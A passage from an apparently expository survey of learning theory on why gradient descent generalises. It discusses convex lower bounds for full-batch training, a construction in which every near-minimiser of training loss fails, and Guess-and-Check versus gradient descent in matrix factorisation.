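| Full batch, tiny steps | $n^{-3/2}$ | $10^6$ | $10^9$ | order $1/\sqrt n$ |

*Never Go Full Batch (in Stochastic Convex Optimization)* (Amir, Carmon and colleagues, 2021) shows that, in sufficiently high dimension, every full-batch method needs order $1/\varepsilon^4$ steps to guarantee an excess risk of $\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for one pass of stochastic gradient descent. The result covers any method that uses the sample only through its average loss and gradient, including methods with momentum, adaptive steps, added noise or a data-independent penalty. A penalty on $\|w\|^2$ does make the exact minimiser generalise,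 but these methods need just as many steps to find that minimiser accurately enough.

### When every good fit is bad

In the constructions above, some weights with minimal training loss also do well on new data, but gradient descent does not find them. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, found a problem in dimension $6n$ where, with probability at least one half, all weights whose training loss is within order $n^{-3/2}$ of the minimum have constant excess risk. This settled a question Feldman asked in 2016.

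The weights have two parts. A linear term pulls one part towards a record of the sample. A convex term couples this record to the other part and pulls that part towards the bad vector $u_A$ for the sample. A small quadratic penalty makes the minimiser unique. The record has to come from the weights, because uniform convergence for linear losses rules out a simpler design in which random noise alone points towards the bad vector.

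The result limits how long one can train, because the excess risk can be constant once the total step length $\eta T$ reaches order $n^{3/2}$, however small the steps are. For shorter runs it can be of order $\sqrt{\eta T/n^{3/2}}$. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, a run with $\eta T=100$ can still have an excess risk of about 0.01. At $\eta T=10{,}000$ the lower bound is 0.1 and the stability bound, of order $\eta T/n$, is already 1, so the worst-case excess risk lies between the two. One-pass descent, regularised minimisation and full-batch descent with tiny steps all succeed on this problem because they stop well short of the minimum.

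### How far the convex examples reach

In these theorems, the adversary chooses the losses and the distribution after $n$, $\eta$ and $T$ are fixed, so the problem changes with the sample size. The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee that holds for all convex problems, but they do not describe how gradient descent behaves on one fixed problem as data accumulates.

The constants are also small, and Livni's explicit lower bound on the excess risk never exceeds 1/139,264 for losses with slope up to 4. The standard guarantee for one-pass descent on such losses, $4/\sqrt n$, falls below that number only after about 300 billion examples, so the proved gap concerns rates.

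Smoothness is a more important restriction. For convex losses whose curvature never exceeds $2/\eta$, the stability bound of $2\eta T/n$ applies, which is only $2/\sqrt n$ with common settings. At a step size of 0.01, every counterexample must therefore have curvature above 200 somewhere, or a kink. The losses of Schliserman and colleagues are differentiable everywhere, but their gradients must change very abruptly. Burla and Livni say that their bounds do not cover smooth losses, and Livni lists long training on smooth losses as an open problem.

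The counterexamples do not apply to the single neuron either, but for a different reason. With bounded weights and inputs, its risk converges uniformly at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension, because its loss depends on the weights only through $w^\top x$. No distribution can therefore make a well-fitted neuron overfit by more than that. The counterexamples use losses such as the largest coordinate of $w$, which cannot be written as a function of a single inner product. Networks with many neurons lie between these cases, and the convex theorems do not determine how they behave.

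### Guessing the weights instead of training them

Another objection to trajectory analysis is that generalisation may not depend on the trajectory. *Guess and Check* draws random weights repeatedly until they fit the training data. If these weights generalise as well as those found by gradient descent, the explanation lies in the architecture, for which most weights that fit the data also generalise well. In experiments on small networks, Chiang and co-authors found that the two methods generalised comparably, whereas Peleg and Hein found that gradient descent generalised better, especially for wide networks.

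*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that the answer can be yes or no in *matrix factorisation*. The learner must recover a low-rank matrix from a few linear measurements, and writes its estimate as a product of weight matrices, possibly with an activation between them. The number of factors corresponds to depth and their inner dimension to width.

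Guess and Check fails as the width increases. For an activation with $\sigma(-z)=-\sigma(z)$, such as tanh or the identity, the product of wide random factors behaves like a matrix of independent Gaussian entries. The parts of such a matrix that are measured are independent of the parts that aren't, so fitting the data gives no information about the unmeasured parts. Alexander and colleagues prove that the probability of a good estimate, given a good fit, approaches the probability for a single random draw that ignores the data. For Gaussian draws the difference is of order $1/\sqrt m$ at width $m$. Soltanolkotabi and co-authors had already proved that gradient descent from a small random start recovers the matrix when there are two linear factors and the measurements are well spread, so in that case the training algorithm is provably responsible for the success.

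Increasing the depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random square matrices is close to rank one, because its largest singular value becomes much larger than the others. If the true matrix also has rank one, nearly every random draw that fits the measurements has a product close to it. With $L$ linear factors, normalised so that the product has norm 1, the probability that a fitting draw generalises badly is of order $1/L$.

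The experiments used $5\times5$ matrices of rank one and 15 measurements. These leave ten of the 25 dimensions undetermined, but a rank-one matrix has only nine free parameters, so the data suffice for a learner that favours low rank. Over eight trials per setting, Guess and Check got worse as width increased, until it was no better than chance, but its performance approached that of gradient descent as depth increased to ten. Gradient descent did well throughout with identity and tanh activations. With a leaky ReLU, which the theorems do not cover, it did less well in the width experiments. Alexander and colleagues could not test the ordinary ReLU because too few random draws fitted the data.

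The depth theorem assumes that the true matrix has rank one, which is the structure that deep random products favour. This preference could hurt when the true matrix has higher rank. The width theorem fixes the allowed training loss before the width grows, so it does not rule out that a much stricter fit would help Guess and Check at any given width.
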